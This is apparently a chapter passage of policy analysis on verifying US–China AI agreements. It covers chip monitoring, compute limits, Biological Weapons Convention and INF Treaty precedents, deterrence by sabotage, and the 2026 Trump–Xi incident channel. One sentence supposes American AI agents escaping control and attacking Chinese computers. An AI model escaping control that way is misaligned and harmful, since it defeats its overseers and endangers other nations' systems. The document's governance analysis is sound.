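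Inspectors would have a better chance inside a declared data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A monitoring device might record the data passing between chips. The owner would declare what the chips had been doing, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen pieces of the work on computers both sides trusted. If 1% of the declared pieces were false, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI in this way, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined attempt to fool them.

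A state could also try to hide training runs in small data centres. A draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so a cheat would have to hide many more to finish sooner.

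A fixed limit on computing power becomes less useful as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a banned model two years later with an eighth of the computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting chips could therefore support an agreement for some years, but probably not forever.

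The use of AI to improve AI is the hardest activity to check. A model designing its successor uses the same chips, in much the same way, as a model writing software for a customer, and many useful research experiments are small. Amodei's proposed limit on how fast AI can improve itself would therefore be difficult to verify, even though it asks for less than a full pause. A stricter rule is in some ways easier to check, because if a treaty required a data centre to shut down, inspectors would only have to confirm that the power was off.

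### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons but allows work for peaceful or protective purposes. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its weapons programme after signing. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and the government hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Moscow blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but did not learn how large the programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat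 institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the breach in 1992.

The lack of inspections also hid American restraint. The United States had given up biological weapons on its own in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind when he toured their old weapons sites in December 1991. If a state restrains itself but doesn't let its rival check, the rival may not show restraint in return.

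Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system for the treaty. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put companies' trade secrets at risk. AI companies have similar worries about outside evaluators, and would presumably worry more about inspectors working for a rival government.

### A treaty with inspectors at the factory gate

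The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline in 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Each side declared its missiles and their locations. Inspectors from the other side then checked the declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed and returned at short notice to look for more.

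Each country could also station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like part of a banned one, so American inspectors measured and X-rayed what left the plant. Inspectors of AI data centres would likewise have to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, which American intelligence later said Russia had begun developing by the mid-2000s. Russia denied it. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and American officials complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. Inspections had helped remove a whole class of weapons, but they could not make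 either country want to keep the treaty 30 years later.

### Whether AI is more like missiles or germs

Inspectors can count AI chips, as they can missiles, and the largest data centres are easier to find than a laboratory growing anthrax. In other respects AI is more like biology. The same data centre can produce a medical model or a cyberweapon, just as a Biopreparat factory could produce vaccines or anthrax. Pausing a training run is easier to reverse than destroying a missile, because the developer can resume from a saved copy. A spy can also carry a finished model away on a few disks.

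The INF Treaty also had the advantage of a simple rule. It banned every missile of a certain type, so finding a single one would prove a breach. An AI treaty that allowed some training would need inspectors to measure how much. A treaty that covered only the United States and China would eventually draw complaints that other countries were free to continue.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors then have to look almost everywhere, and they learn secrets in the process. AI has both problems. A treaty that covered only the largest training runs would reduce them, because inspectors would need to visit far fewer sites.

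AI could also leave much less time to respond to cheating. Under the INF Treaty, both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither could dominate the other by cheating. The United States could therefore safely spend five years complaining before it withdrew. If a secret AI project could produce a decisive strategic advantage in months, evidence that arrived five years late would be useless. Governments that doubt AI can bring such an advantage have less to fear from late detection and can accept weaker inspections.

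### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other with threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, propose what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. No state would make an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could begin by spying and then secretly corrupt training runs with cyberattacks. If that failed, they could openly attack the power stations that supply the data centres, and finally the data centres themselves.

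Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments state clearly what they would attack and in what order, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

The proposal to deter racing through the threat of sabotage does not require rival states to trust each other. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint. If sabotage would reduce the racer's payoff to 1, racing against a restrained rival becomes worse on average than mutual restraint once the chance of successful sabotage is more than one in three.

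But a state has to detect a rival's bid for superintelligence before it can respond. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, such a bid may look like an ordinary training run. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often wrong. States could miss a real bid or attack in response to an imaginary one. If two countries both kept an agreement for ten years, and there was a 5% chance each year that one of them would wrongly conclude the other was cheating, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%.

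Sabotage might also fail. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states could not count on an attack to stop a rival's project quickly and completely. Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq then started a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. A government whose data centre had been attacked might likewise move its work underground, where spies and inspectors would have trouble finding it.

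The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate, since the United States and China, unlike Iraq, have nuclear weapons. A cyberattack on a power station could look like the first move in a war. Even secret attacks could be destabilising, because a government might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems, and both sides could then expect to win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war over data centres as things stand. But they add that either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if it could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The threat of sabotage therefore becomes more believable as AI advances, but a mistake also becomes more dangerous.

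A state might also attack even if no agreement has broken down. In a preventive war, a country fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose a government rates the harm of war at 30 and the harm of domination by its rival at 80. It would prefer war if it thought the chance of domination was above 37.5%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory.

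Inspections would make deterrence safer by reducing false alarms. The threat of a response would, in turn, give states a reason to keep agreements that inspectors could check. A government that caught its rival cheating could respond by resuming its own training or cutting off chip sales, with much less risk of war than an attack would carry.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. After the first meeting, in Beijing, a Chinese spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

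Expectations for the September summit in Washington were low. On the day he welcomed Xi to the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. But the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports that Xi named AI first among the subjects to discuss.

The summit still produced two written commitments. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) records an agreement to set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times'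 *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists the same commitments in almost the same words. The main difference is that it calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither commitment limits what either country may develop, defines an incident, or requires anyone to report one.

A hotline for AI incidents could still prevent a disaster. If American AI agents escaped control and attacked Chinese computers, a quick call might persuade the Chinese government that nobody had ordered the attack. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times before the agreement that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

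Trump ruled out going further. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said the United States was at least a year ahead of China and would not be "putting on brakes", and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Any serious inspection would require that openness. The INF Treaty shows that the side with more to give up can accept such terms. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the treaty, but Gorbachev wanted an agreement.

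In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described more ambitious plans for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This exchange would help each country recognise a dangerous model, but it would not let either check the other's models.

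Accounts of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differ. The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), lists one agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. On AI, it reports only an appeal by Xi, and it mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Trump and Bessent each announced something different the next day.

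| Subject | Who reported it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | China, quoting Xi | The two countries *should* coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump | He and Xi agreed to have some |
| Military decisions | Bessent | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved |

KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details of the guardrails and did not say when the two sides would negotiate them. His remark was still a clear change of tone from September. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

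That understanding has a precedent. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) describes as the first such statement by China. Bessent's version would cover much more, but its scope is unclear. In the interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he referred first to "any military decisions" and later only to a "major military operation", so a drone that chose its own target might break the first rule but not the second.

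TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Outsiders could hardly monitor it, because an army can remove a human from a decision by changing its software. Even if both governments kept the promise perfectly, it would not slow AI development. Bessent himself said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

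The 2026 commitments are weaker than the Biological Weapons Convention because they contain no written ban, but they may be a beginning. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and later signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons. However, the INF Treaty came 24 years after the hotline, and few people in the AI industry expect to have that much time.

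### Whether chip controls and cooperation can go together

The United States tightened its chip controls while discussing guardrails. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued new restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that one such rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

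Amodei still wants both policies at once, and his November essay applauds the incident channel. Export controls make it less risky for the United States to slow down and give it something to offer in return for inspections. They also need not prevent an agreement, since Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the INF negotiations.

But those restrictions were not aimed mainly at the missiles the treaty removed, whereas chip controls affect what an AI treaty would limit. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Xi objected to the controls in 2024, telling Biden that a major country should not pursue "small yard, high fences".

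How the two policies fit together would depend on a treaty's terms. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has ten million advanced chips and China has two million. If each country agreed to use only half of its chips for AI development, the United States would keep its five-to-one advantage. If each agreed to use no more than two million, China would match the United States without giving up any of its own use. The United States would prefer the first rule and China the second, and American controls that kept China's total low would make the second rule harder for the United States to accept.

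Controls may also make verification harder in the long run. Sellers have records of the American chips China buys, but foreign governments have to estimate how many chips China makes itself. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips", but also that if the United States did not sell them, "they'll make them themselves". Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because China was trying to develop its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, access to better American chips is still a valuable offer, but its value will fall as China catches up.

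The United States could offer China better chips on condition that they carry monitoring devices. China would have to trust the devices, which would be difficult. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, an earlier chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. Beijing would probably accept monitoring only if Chinese engineers could help design the devices and take them apart, and only if American data centres used them too.
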